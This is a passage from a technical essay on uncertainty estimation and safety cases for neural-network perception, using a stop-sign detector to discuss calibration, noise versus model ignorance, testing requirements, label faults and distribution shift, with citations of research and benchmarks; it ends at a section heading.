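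The estimate can also be too low. A network that has memorized its training distances has almost no training error left, so the same loss pushes the variance toward zero. Averaging over several networks doesn't help if they all have the same fault. The noise estimate therefore has its own epistemic uncertainty, which a developer ignores by counting the estimate against the failure budget as a known rate.

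The irreducible part also depends on the sensor, and CIFAR-10, a standard set of test images, shows how much this can matter. It consists of internet pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. For a later version, CIFAR-10H, other researchers showed these pictures to people and recorded about 50 votes for each. Ushio and colleagues used the votes to estimate the lowest possible error rate for telling animals from vehicles. Their estimate was higher than the 0.05 percent error rate of an actual network.

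No classifier can have a lower long-run error rate than the true Bayes error. Ishida and colleagues concluded from their own comparison that such networks may have reached this limit or be about to, and they warn that a network that seems to beat the limit may have been tuned too closely to the test images. Ushio and colleagues instead attribute such a result to the votes, because people who see only the shrunken picture are less sure than those who label the original. This explanation fits how the two sets of labels were made. They correct the votes using one true label per image, which works if the votes rank the images correctly from least to most likely to show an animal. Without this correction, an estimate from human votes may not be a lower limit on the network's error.

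Even a correct estimate of data noise would give only a lower bound on the detector's error, since it leaves out 3 of the 4 percentage points. A lower bound that falls within the failure budget therefore doesn't show that the design is good enough.

The Bayes error counts both misses and false alarms, whereas the budget covers only dangerous failures, which for this detector are the misses. For objects that look like the faded stop sign, the Bayes predictor always outputs "no sign" and so misses the 10 percent that are signs. A cautious detector outputs "sign" for all of them, so it misses none but is wrong 90 percent of the time. The noise is the same in both cases, so it can't determine the rate of misses.

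Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured this trade-off for a detector of cars, pedestrians and other objects. They adjusted its threshold separately for each condition so that it would miss no more than 20 percent of objects. False alarms then ranged from 1.6 per image in the easiest condition to 117 at night. A failure rate thus depends on both the noise and how many needless stops a manufacturer will accept.

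### Calibration

A developer can leave the error undivided and ask whether the network's confidence matches its record. A network is calibrated if, of all the predictions it makes with a confidence of 80 percent, 80 percent are correct, and likewise for every other level. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this as

P(prediction correct | confidence = p) = p, for all p from 0 to 1.

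The usual measure of how far a network falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). The developer sorts the test predictions into M bins by confidence, for example 0.8 to 0.9, and compares each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|, for m from 1 to M,

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 90 percent and are correct 85 percent of the time, and the other 400 have an average confidence of 70 percent and are correct 80 percent of the time. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. The overall averages, 82 percent confidence and 83 percent accuracy, would have hidden most of this, because overconfidence in one bin offsets underconfidence in the other. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also give the maximum calibration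 error, which is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.10.

Calibration solves one of the problems with the noise estimate, which is that it leaves out errors that come from ignorance. A calibrated network's average confidence equals its accuracy, so its average doubt equals its full error rate. If a calibrated version of the detector were wrong on 4 percent of images, its average confidence would be 96 percent. But the developer needs labeled images from the operational profile to check the calibration, and counting the errors in those images already gives the error rate for the budget. Confidence is still useful because it can differ from image to image, so the car can slow down when confidence is low.

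Calibrated probabilities don't necessarily differ between images in a useful way. Ushio and colleagues imagine two equally common classes that can be told apart without error, and a procedure that gives every image a 50 percent probability of belonging to each class. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, since half of the images belong to each class. An engineer who estimated the Bayes error from them would get 50 percent, although the true value is zero.

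### Ninety clear images and ten foggy ones

Suppose that 90 percent of a detector's images are clear and 10 percent are foggy, and that the detector's confidence is 95 percent for every image.

| Weather | Share of images | Confidence | Correct | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 95% | 98% | 36% |
| Foggy | 10% | 95% | 68% | 64% |
| All | 100% | 95% | 95% | 100% |

The detector has an expected calibration error of zero overall, but in fog it is wrong 32 percent of the time, more than six times as often as its confidence implies.

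The errors look like noise to a developer who sees only the total, because the model gets about one image in twenty wrong and no pattern is visible without weather records. The usual uncertainty measures also make the errors look like noise. If, for each image, all members of an ensemble had 95 percent confidence in the same answer, the entropy calculation would give 0.29 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty.

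Yet most of these errors look like systematic failures. The detector will fail on about a third of the images again the next time the car is driven in fog, and an engineer can produce the same failures by adding artificial fog to clear pictures. Suppose the training photographs contained hardly any fog, and the developer cuts the error rate in fog from 32 to 8 percent by adding several thousand foggy photographs and retraining. Then 24 of the 32 percentage points came from a gap in the training data, which a change to the development process removed. Some of the remaining 8 points may be true noise, where the fog hides the sign completely and only another sensor would help.

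Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that neural networks have a form of random failure even though they are software. If a pedestrian in an image moves slightly, the network's answer may change, and nobody can predict when, just as nobody knows the state of every atom in a chip. This fairly describes errors scattered over all kinds of images, but not the fog errors, which an engineer can predict from the weather report. Aravantinos and Schlicht also write that a systematic failure is reproducible and that there is "zero acceptable reason for not fixing it".

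Taylor and colleagues found a milder case in about a thousand real traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms. They set the detector's threshold so that it should miss at most 20 percent of objects. With a single threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25.1 percent of objects in fog, and its miss rate there exceeded the limit in 98 percent of 200 random splits of the photographs into calibration and test sets. With a separate threshold for each kind of weather, it missed between 18.8 and 19.4 percent in all four.

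Separating the weather conditions doesn't completely solve the problem, because the foggy images could include both thin fog, where the detector does well, and thick fog, where it does badly. *Beyond calibration* (2022) uses the term "grouping loss" for the error that remains among predictions with the same confidence, and gives examples of accurate and calibrated classifiers for which it is high.

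An object detector's ECE also leaves out the objects that the detector misses, because they have no confidence scores. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, tested five detectors trained on clear daytime scenes. On similar scenes, YOLO11m had an ECE of only 0.021 but missed 45 percent of the pedestrians. In rain, its ECE was even lower, at 0.016, but it found only about 39 percent of the buses. A low ECE is therefore no evidence about misses, the failures that the stop-sign detector's budget is for.

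### Checking a probability of one in ten thousand

*Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) describes a factory where a network inspects products and passes the doubtful ones to a person. The manager might require that fewer than 1 in 10,000 products leave the factory with a defect. Suppose the network's uncertainty estimates imply that the factory meets this requirement, and the manager wants to check.

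The formula used earlier for failure-free demands gives the number of trials, n. For 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁴, (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ has to be at most 0.05:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 10⁻⁴) ≈ 29,956.

About 30,000 trials without a failure are therefore enough, or roughly 3/p for a target failure probability of p. One failure raises the total needed to about 47,000, and two raise it to about 63,000. Even a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, ten times better than required, has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials and so needing more trials.

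Testing each condition separately requires even more images. If 10 percent of images are foggy, a random sample of 30,000 contains about 3,000 foggy ones. If the detector gets all 30,000 right, this shows only that its failure probability in fog is below about 10⁻³, ten times the target. To confirm a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ in fog, a developer needs 30,000 foggy images, which means collecting about 300,000 images in total.

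The method that Taylor and colleagues use to set their thresholds also needs many calibration images when the limit is low. It adds to the calibration images one imaginary image in which the detector misses everything, and requires the average share of missed objects, including that image, to stay within the limit. With 100 real images and a limit of 20 percent, the average share missed in the real images can be at most 19.2 percent. A limit of 10⁻⁴ requires at least 9,999 real images, even if the detector misses nothing in them. This is fewer than the 30,000 needed for 95 percent confidence because the method guarantees only the average result over many possible calibration sets, not 95 percent confidence in the set at hand.

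Calibration measurements are far too coarse for such targets. If a network assigns 99.99 percent confidence to every prediction and is right 99 percent of the time, its failure rate is 100 times what its confidence implies. Yet its ECE is only 0.0099, which most researchers would consider excellent.

### How well calibrated current models are

Guo and colleagues made miscalibration a well-known problem in 2017. Small networks of earlier decades had been fairly well calibrated, but the larger ones of the 2010s were more accurate and much too confident. A 110-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5 percent on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. Values between 4 and 10 percent were typical across their image and text tests. They linked the problem to larger networks and weaker use of techniques that keep a network's weights small. Once a large network classifies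 almost all its training images correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. It then also becomes more confident on new images, which it often misclassifies.

Their remedy is temperature scaling. A network computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by a single number, T, before the conversion, and the developer chooses T to fit a set of labeled images that the network hasn't trained on. With two classes and T = 2, a confidence of 98 percent becomes 88 percent. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5 to 1.3 percent.

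Some newer image classifiers are underconfident rather than overconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested six networks on ImageNet, which has a thousand categories. The newer ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2 percent and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, mostly because it was underconfident. The older Vision Transformer had an accuracy of 81.8 percent and an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer. A developer who used ConvNeXt's raw confidence in a failure budget would budget for too many failures, which is safe but might rule out a good design.

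Models that combine images and language were still mostly overconfident in 2025. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) evaluated how sure such models said they were of their answers and found an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.25 in most settings. Models trained to reason about images were the exception and did better.

Results for the language models of 2026 vary widely. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for the probability that each answer was correct. They scored each model by the average squared difference between this probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random among the four options and always answering "25 percent" would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103, but five models did worse than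 random guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. It was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books, yet slightly underconfident on questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid. An average over the question types would hide this difference, as it would with clear and foggy images.

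*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models to fill gaps in proofs and found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.27 for Gemini 3. At the highest of five confidence levels, GPT-5.2's error was 0.008, but Gemini 3.1's was 0.12.

Models with the same average confidence can also differ in accuracy. In a chart-reading test in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro both had an average confidence of about 98 percent, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97.1 percent of the time and Gemini-3.1-Pro 84.3 percent. Fable 5 matched the accuracy of GPT-5.6-sol with an average confidence of only 89 percent.

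Models can become overconfident again on harder tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open geometry conjectures that it rated itself at least 50 percent likely to settle. It settled far fewer than its probabilities implied, although it tended to give higher probabilities to the ones it settled.

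### What recalibration repairs

Temperature scaling divides all of a network's scores by the same number. This changes the network's confidence but leaves the highest score highest, so the network makes exactly as many mistakes as before. If a developer takes the figure in the failure budget from the network's confidence, recalibration corrects that figure but does not by itself make the component safer. The remaining calibration error is also large by the standards of safety engineering. On CIFAR-100 it was 1.3 percent, about 130 times a failure probability of 10⁻⁴.

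Ordinary temperature scaling would not change the confidence of the detector in the fog example, since it already matches the detector's overall accuracy. Recalibrating separately for each kind of weather would change its confidence to 98 percent in clear weather and 68 percent in fog. The detector would still be wrong on 32 percent of foggy images until somebody retrained it or added a sensor, but the car could respond to the lower confidence by slowing down.

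Aravantinos and Schlicht consider this use as a warning the most promising one. They propose to judge uncertainty estimates by diagnostic coverage, a measure from ISO 26262 for the share of faults that a monitoring mechanism detects. The developer picks a threshold and counts how many errors fall below it, without having to interpret particular uncertainty values. If the detector reports 95 percent confidence for every image, any threshold flags either all of the images or none, so the warning is useless even though the detector is perfectly calibrated. After recalibration by weather, a threshold of 80 percent flags the foggy tenth of the images, which contains 64 percent of the errors. The budget then has to cover the undetected errors on 1.8 percent of all images, plus whatever goes wrong after a warning. This requires the car to detect fog, which the camera-based weather recognition that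 Taylor and colleagues tried could not do reliably.

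## Estimates of model ignorance as evidence about systematic faults

Noise estimates leave out errors that come from the model's ignorance. A developer who accepts the matching thesis would take a low epistemic score as a sign that few systematic faults remain. Four families of methods produce such a score for each image.

### How a network gets an epistemic score

A Bayesian neural network replaces each adjustable number in an ordinary network with a probability distribution. Before training, the developer chooses a distribution p(θ) over all possible settings θ of these numbers. Bayes' rule then combines it with the training data D:

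p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) · p(θ) / p(D).

Training raises the probability of settings that make the training labels likely. The epistemic score for an image measures how much the predictions of the plausible settings differ. Suppose there were only two settings, initially equally probable. For snowy signs, one gives a 90 percent probability of a sign and the other 10 percent, so the score, measured as mutual information, is 0.53 bits. One photograph of a snowy sign labeled "sign" raises the probability of the better setting to 90 percent and lowers the score to 0.21 bits. A second photograph lowers it to 0.03 bits.

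A real network has millions of parameters. Weiss and Tonella (2021) explain in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* that the exact calculation quickly becomes infeasible, so developers approximate it.

Monte Carlo dropout is a cheap approximation. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons, the network's computing units, at every step. Developers normally turn it off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the same image through the network T times. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), which applies the method to signals from optical pulse sensors, calculates the epistemic variance as

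(1/T) Σ (μₜ − μ̄)², for t from 1 to T,

where μₜ is the prediction of run t and μ̄ is the average prediction. If four runs put a stop sign at 38, 40, 41 and 41 meters, the prediction is 40 meters and the epistemic variance is 1.5 square meters. Each run also outputs its own estimate of the noise, and the average of those is the aleatoric variance.

A deep ensemble compares the outputs of separately trained networks. *probly* (2026), a paper on a software library of uncertainty methods, uses ten networks that differ in their random starting weights and random batches of training images. Weiss and Tonella report that ensembles have outperformed Monte Carlo dropout in published comparisons, but ten networks take ten times as much training as one.

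Evidential deep learning needs only one network and one run. The network outputs a distribution over probabilities instead of a single probability. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) describes the two-class case, in which the network outputs the two parameters of a beta distribution, α and β. These work like counts of imaginary examples with and without a sign. The predicted probability of a sign is α/(α + β), and a small total count means high epistemic uncertainty. With α = 9 and β = 1, the network predicts 90 percent with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, while α = 90 and β = 10 give the same prediction with a standard deviation of 3 points.

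The training labels show whether a photograph contains a sign, but not how uncertain the model should be about it. Most evidential methods therefore add a loss term that penalizes low uncertainty, and the developer chooses the term's weight, λ.

### Three uses for the score

During development, the score could help developers find gaps in the training data. They would run the detector on many unlabeled photographs, look at those with the highest scores, and notice that many show snow. They would then label more snowy photographs and retrain the detector.

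They could then measure again and, if the score were now low throughout the target application scope, argue that the gaps were closed. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, come close to this idea. One of the main uncertainties they list for a learned component is whether the training data represent the conditions of use, and they want engineers to reduce uncertainty until they are as certain "as reasonably possible". However, their notion of uncertainty is much wider than a network's score and includes doubts about the environment and the specification.

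The score could also set off warnings while the car is driving. Weiss and Tonella propose a supervisor, a program that rejects the network's prediction and starts a safe fallback, such as stopping at the side of the road, whenever the prediction's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. One of their examples is a self-driving car that crashed into an overturned truck, probably because its training data contained too few overturned trucks.

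These uses require different things of the score. A warning is useful if errors tend to come with high scores, and a search for gaps is useful if it finds some. To argue that the gaps are closed, a developer needs low scores to mean that few faults remain.

### When every member agrees on the wrong answer

A low estimate of model ignorance doesn't show that a model is free of systematic faults. For example, if a mistaken instruction leads annotators to label every crossing guard's stop sign "no sign", a model trained on those labels can learn to miss these signs while its estimated ignorance about them remains low.

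The effect of more data is easy to calculate for an idealized learner that judges the guards' signs only by their own labels and starts by treating every probability as equally plausible. After n photographs labeled "no sign", it gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that the next one shows a sign. Suppose, as before, that missing a sign is 100 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, so the car should brake if the probability is above 1/101.

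| Guards' signs in the training data | Predicted probability of a sign | Epistemic uncertainty | Car brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 bits | Yes |
| 10 | 8.3% | 0.05 bits | Yes |
| 100 | 0.98% | 0.006 bits | No |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0006 bits | No |

The car brakes as a precaution when it has no data on these signs, but drives on when it has 100 photographs of them. The car becomes more dangerous even though its epistemic score improves at every step.

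An ensemble does no better, because all its members train on the same wrong labels and agree on "no sign". Ordinary testing doesn't reveal the fault either if the same annotators labeled the test photographs, since every miss counts as a correct answer. The algorithm works as its developers trained it to, but not as they intended. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) describes this kind of problem in its discussion of ISO/PAS 21448, a standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction.

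None of these scores includes the developers' doubt about the labeling instructions, because all four methods take the labels as given. A Bayesian could add a probability that the instructions are wrong, but photographs labeled under those instructions wouldn't change it, since the labels would be the same either way. To find out whether the instructions are wrong, somebody has to compare the labels with what the car is supposed to do.

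Networks can also agree on a wrong answer when the labels are right. Suppose nearly all the signs in the training photographs stand on poles, and the trained networks rely on the pole to recognise them. If a sign at roadworks is fixed to a barrier instead, all ten members may miss it. They share their data and their design, so nothing ensures that they make different mistakes. Members that start from the same pretrained network share even more. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) adapted three copies of one pretrained image classifier to a new task and got much smaller epistemic scores than from networks trained from scratch. Some of the reduction may be justified, because pretraining supplies information, but the copies also inherit any shortcut that the original learned.

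The wrong type of model has a similar effect. Suppose the distance to a stop sign in meters is 1,000 divided by its height in pixels, and a developer fits a straight line to signs between 20 and 100 pixels high. A sign 60 pixels high is 16.7 meters away, but the best line puts it at 20.1 meters, so the car brakes too late. If the heights are evenly spread and the measured distances have 1 meter of noise, the distances predicted at this height by lines fitted to separate samples of 100 photographs have a standard deviation of about 0.4 meters. With 10,000 photographs per sample, the standard deviation falls to 0.04 meters, but the error is still about 3.5 meters.

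Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, propose a definition of epistemic uncertainty that includes this error. For squared errors, it is

(spread of the plausible truths) + (average plausible truth − prediction)².

The plausible truths are the functions that could have produced the training data, whether or not the developer's model can represent them. Disagreement between networks can at best estimate the spread. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) cites supporting experiments by Jiménez and colleagues, who retrained models on many data sets from a known process and found that the epistemic scores captured part of the variation between models but none of their shared bias.

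A high score doesn't imply a fault either. Five networks might give probabilities of 55, 60, 85, 95 and 99 percent that a snowy picture of a stop sign shows a stop sign. The networks disagree widely, but all five classify the picture correctly, and so does their average. If the training data included few snowy photographs, the high score is appropriate because the data didn't guarantee this success, but an engineer who investigates the picture will find no error to correct.

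### Telling ignorance from noise

Even without wrong labels or shared mistakes, the score has to respond to ignorance and not to noise. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested this in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, the source of the high correlations mentioned earlier. They reimplemented 19 uncertainty methods and ran all of them on CIFAR-10 and 18 on the much larger ImageNet. Twelve of the methods produce a range of predictions for each image, so the researchers could apply the entropy calculation and compare how the aleatoric and epistemic scores ranked the test images. The rank correlation between the two scores was between 0.78 and 0.99 on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods on CIFAR-10.

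Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because ImageNet contains relatively few ambiguous images and networks therefore learn less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues put the unavoidable part at 0.45 or less. They also showed that taking the two scores from different methods can weaken the correlation, which was only 0.15 when they paired an ordinary network's entropy with a measure of distance from the training data.

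de Jong and colleagues object that a high correlation doesn't prove failure. If ignorance and noise occur together in the data, accurate estimates of them must be correlated too. Paplhám and colleagues support this with data sets in which many people labeled each image. They used the votes as the true probabilities and calculated the network's regret, which is the amount by which its expected loss on an image exceeds that of the best possible predictor. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation between regret and true noise was 0.87. Much of the correlation that Mucsányi and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 could therefore be real. On the other image sets it was at most 0.62, so the objection may not hold as well elsewhere.

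A more direct test changes one kind of uncertainty and checks whether only the matching score changes. De Jong and colleagues trained networks on 1 to 100 percent of the data, which should affect only the epistemic score. They then randomly shuffled 0 to 100 percent of the labels, which should affect mainly the aleatoric score. On CIFAR-10, the aleatoric score rose as the training set grew, although the noise in the data had not changed. In Wimmer and colleagues' experiments, it mostly fell. The direction may depend on how long the networks train, but the score should have stayed constant and did not in either study.

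The epistemic score did better. For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, its correlation with the error rate was 0.97 when the researchers varied the amount of data, and only 0.015 when they shuffled labels. The aleatoric score followed the error rate closely in both experiments. For the copies of the pretrained network, both scores responded strongly to both changes, with correlations of about 0.9 or more where there should have been none. Many developers now start from pretrained networks, so the good result on ImageNet may not apply to their products.

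Even that good result has a drawback for safety engineers. Shuffled labels imitate careless annotation, which is a fault in the development process. An epistemic score that does not respond to shuffled labels works as intended, but it does not reveal that fault. The aleatoric score rises when labels are randomly wrong, but both scores fall when labels are consistently wrong, as with the crossing guards' signs.

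Wizgall and colleagues compared 17 methods of estimating uncertainty. They took the inputs of 13 real data sets, such as measurements of wines, and generated the outputs from functions they chose, so that they could calculate the true uncertainty at every point. Across 312 tasks, the methods' average rank correlations with the true uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic scores and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric scores. Every method tracked the spread of the plausible truths better than the full epistemic uncertainty, which includes the network's own bias. The straight-line example showed the same weakness. All the tasks involved predicting numbers, so the results may differ for classifiers such as the stop-sign detector.

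Paplhám and colleagues tested whether knowing a network's regret helps developers choose which images to label. On image sets from fields such as microscopy, they chose images by their true regret, which no developer could know in practice. The retrained networks typically did no better than with randomly chosen images, and with one label per training image the median result was 4 percent worse. On a set of faces labeled with estimated ages, the same method beat random choice by 2.8 or 7.5 percent, depending on how they trained the network.

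This is because labeling a rare kind of image does little to improve average performance, even if the network is very bad at that kind. A developer who wants the highest average accuracy should therefore use another criterion. But a safety engineer may well want to label examples of a rare and dangerous case, so the experiment is weaker evidence than it seems against using the score to look for gaps.

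### What an evidential network's score depends on

Evidential learning has attracted the heaviest criticism. Bengs and colleagues argued in 2022 that epistemic uncertainty should shrink as the training set grows and vanish with unlimited data, but that evidential training doesn't guarantee this. In 2023, they added that the existing loss functions don't reward accurate estimates of epistemic uncertainty the way ordinary ones reward accurate probabilities.

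Jürgens and colleagues extended the criticism to a wide range of methods. Some evidential losses depend only on the averaged prediction, so the counts 9 and 1 give the same loss as 90 and 10, and training without the extra term can end with either. Other losses average over the predicted distribution and are lowest when it shrinks to a single point, which would represent perfect knowledge. The extra term prevents this, but Jürgens and colleagues prove that its weight λ fixes the total uncertainty over the training examples, regardless of how much uncertainty the data justify.

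They illustrated this with a simulation in which the true probability of one class varied between 50 and 90 percent. To find out how much uncertainty the data justified, they trained an ordinary small network on 100 freshly drawn training sets and measured how much its predictions varied. An evidential network should estimate about the same variation from a single training set. One type estimated almost no variation without the extra term. Adding the term widened the estimated range, but it was still substantially wrong, especially where there were no training data. Values of λ from 0 to 0.5 made little difference to the size of the mismatch.

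Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, derive what many of these networks are trained to output. They found an error in the 2022 proofs by Bengs and colleagues, but arrived at a similar conclusion by a different route. If p is the true probability of a sign, the usual targets with two classes are

α = 1 + p/λ and β = 1 + (1 − p)/λ.

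The number of training photographs does not appear in these formulas. For p = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, the targets are 10 and 2, and the standard deviation is about 10 percentage points. Lowering λ to 0.01 changes the targets to 91 and 11 and the standard deviation to about 3 points. A developer could therefore cut the reported ignorance by more than two thirds by changing λ, without collecting any more photographs. In experiments on real images, the epistemic scores hardly changed as the training set grew, even though accuracy improved.

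Such a score is therefore not evidence that a gap has closed, because it would have been about as low with much less data. Shen and colleagues think that evidential networks are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, a use covered in the next section. They also propose a fix, in which the developer trains several networks on random subsets of the data and then trains one evidential network to reproduce the variation between them. Its score does fall as data accumulate, but the developer has to train the extra networks, and the evidential network would also reproduce any mistake that all of them share.

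### Useful rankings and better methods

Many uses of an epistemic score don't require it to measure ignorance. Weiss and Tonella require only that their supervisor's score rise with the probability or severity of an error. Jürgens and colleagues accept that evidential scores can work well when all that matters is how the images are ranked.

In tests by Mucsányi and colleagues, an ordinary network classified 78.5 percent of ImageNet's images correctly. They then used each method to reject the images it scored as most uncertain, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all possible rejection rates. The average was above 91 percent for every method except the one that measures distance from the training data, but few methods beat the ordinary network's own uncertainty. These results support using some uncertainty score in a supervisor, but they are little evidence that the score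 measures ignorance.

Recent work on image segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel, supports the same conclusion. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which the uncertainty score that theory recommends for a task often did not perform best. A developer who wants warnings should therefore test several scores on the task itself.

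Some networks map very different images to nearly the same internal representation, so the final layers can receive almost the same input for an unfamiliar sign as for a familiar one. Distance-aware methods aim to improve estimates of model ignorance by limiting how far the network can compress such differences. In the benchmark by Wizgall and colleagues, a distance-aware method called SNGP was one of the two best, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the true epistemic uncertainty. A comparable method without this constraint reached 0.38. Adding the constraint to four other single-network methods raised their correlations by about 0.1, but it didn't help ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout.

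Several newer papers also report a cleaner separation between aleatoric and epistemic scores. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025), which covers object tracking in video, reports a correlation between them of 0.048 in one test and below 0.1 in the others. *HybridFlow* (2025) reports the lowest or nearly the lowest correlation of the methods it compares. These figures are weak evidence, since two unrelated sets of random numbers would also have a correlation near zero. Wizgall and colleagues found that the methods with the least entangled scores were not generally the most accurate.

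*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports a more informative result, in which the two scores behaved as they should. The epistemic score tracked the network's errors, whereas the aleatoric score was nearly the same for right and wrong answers and followed disagreement between human annotators where the data recorded it.

None of these improvements would reveal the faulty labeling instructions. After 1,000 photographs, the crossing guards' signs lie well inside the training data, so a distance-aware uncertainty score is low for them too, and the network's answers match the labels.

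### Finding faults without showing their absence

Suppose the developers divide the target application scope into 100 conditions, and the detector has a systematic fault in ten of them. Six of the faults are gaps in the training data, and the other four come from wrong labeling instructions or shared shortcuts. The epistemic score is high in 15 conditions, which include five of the six gaps and ten conditions without any fault. The score is therefore valuable for finding faults, because engineers who examine these 15 conditions find a fault in one out of three, compared with one in ten if they chose conditions at random.

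The developers then collect more data for the 15 conditions and retrain, after which the score is low in all 100 conditions. Five faults remain, and four of them never produced any disagreement. If there had been 40 such faults, the scores could have been the same. Collecting data until every score is low also makes the score less useful, because it mostly removes the faults that the score can detect.

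A safety case can therefore cite the five repaired gaps as faults that the developers found and removed, with test results from before and after the repairs, but the 100 low scores aren't evidence that no other faults exist. For the crossing guards' signs, the developers need someone to check the labeling instructions against the traffic rules, or a set of test photographs labeled by people who have never seen those instructions.

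## Distribution shift and the limits of a tested failure rate

Tests on independently labeled photographs give a valid failure rate for the detector, but only for the conditions in which the photographs were taken. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. Its several forms affect the matching thesis differently.

### Three ways the data can change

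In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but each input keeps its meaning. The failure rate then changes even though the network is the same, as with the snowy signs in the ski resort. The detector in the fog example is wrong on 2 percent of clear images and 32 percent of foggy ones. Its overall error rate is 5 percent when 10 percent of images are foggy, but 14 percent on a coastal route where 40 percent are foggy. Its estimates of noise and ignorance for any given image stay the same. A developer who had entered 0.05 in the failure budget, treating the rate as a property of the detector like a chip's breakdown rate, would underestimate the error rate on the coastal route by a factor of almost three. The separate rates for clear and foggy images still hold, so an engineer who had measured them could calculate the new overall rate from weather records.

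The correct label for an input can also change. Suppose the law lets drivers ignore construction workers' hand-held stop signs, so the developer correctly labels them "no sign". If a new law then makes these signs binding, the detector is wrong about every one of them from that day on. The failures are systematic, yet the network's estimates of noise and ignorance can both be low, as with the crossing guards' signs. The new law changes neither estimate, because both depend only on the picture and the training data.

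Finally, the car may meet something entirely new, such as a stop sign made of blinking LEDs when all the training photographs show painted metal. Developers fitted both estimates to painted signs, so the values for the LED sign are extrapolations. The members of an ensemble may disagree about the sign, which would be a useful warning, or they may all classify it as an advertisement. The matching thesis describes this case well, since the failure is systematic and comes from ignorance, but the epistemic score may still be low.

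### Where shift belongs

Researchers disagree about whether distribution shift is aleatoric or epistemic. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* lists possible shifts in the data after deployment among the aleatoric issues. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, call shift epistemic because it is uncertainty about where the model is valid. *Epistemic Errors of Imperfect Multitask Learners When Distributions Shift* (2025) also treats shift as epistemic. Its theorem bounds a learner's epistemic error in terms of the extent of the shift, the variability of the tasks, the restrictions of the model and the scarcity of data.

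Under the definitions used here, "epistemic" fits better in most cases, since photographs of LED signs would reduce the uncertainty about them. "Aleatoric" is partly justified when only frequencies change, since nobody can predict exactly how foggy next winter will be, and more photographs of stop signs won't help.

Haußmann and colleagues also call shift systematic in practice, because more data from the original conditions doesn't remove it. This fits the matching thesis, but they warn against equating "systematic" with "epistemic". In their classification of sources of uncertainty in physics, instrument noise is systematic and aleatoric, while the effect of having too little data is statistical and epistemic. They also point out that calling shift epistemic doesn't guarantee that an uncertainty estimate will rise when shift occurs. Most methods are calibrated only for data drawn independently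 from one fixed distribution.

### What happens to the estimates

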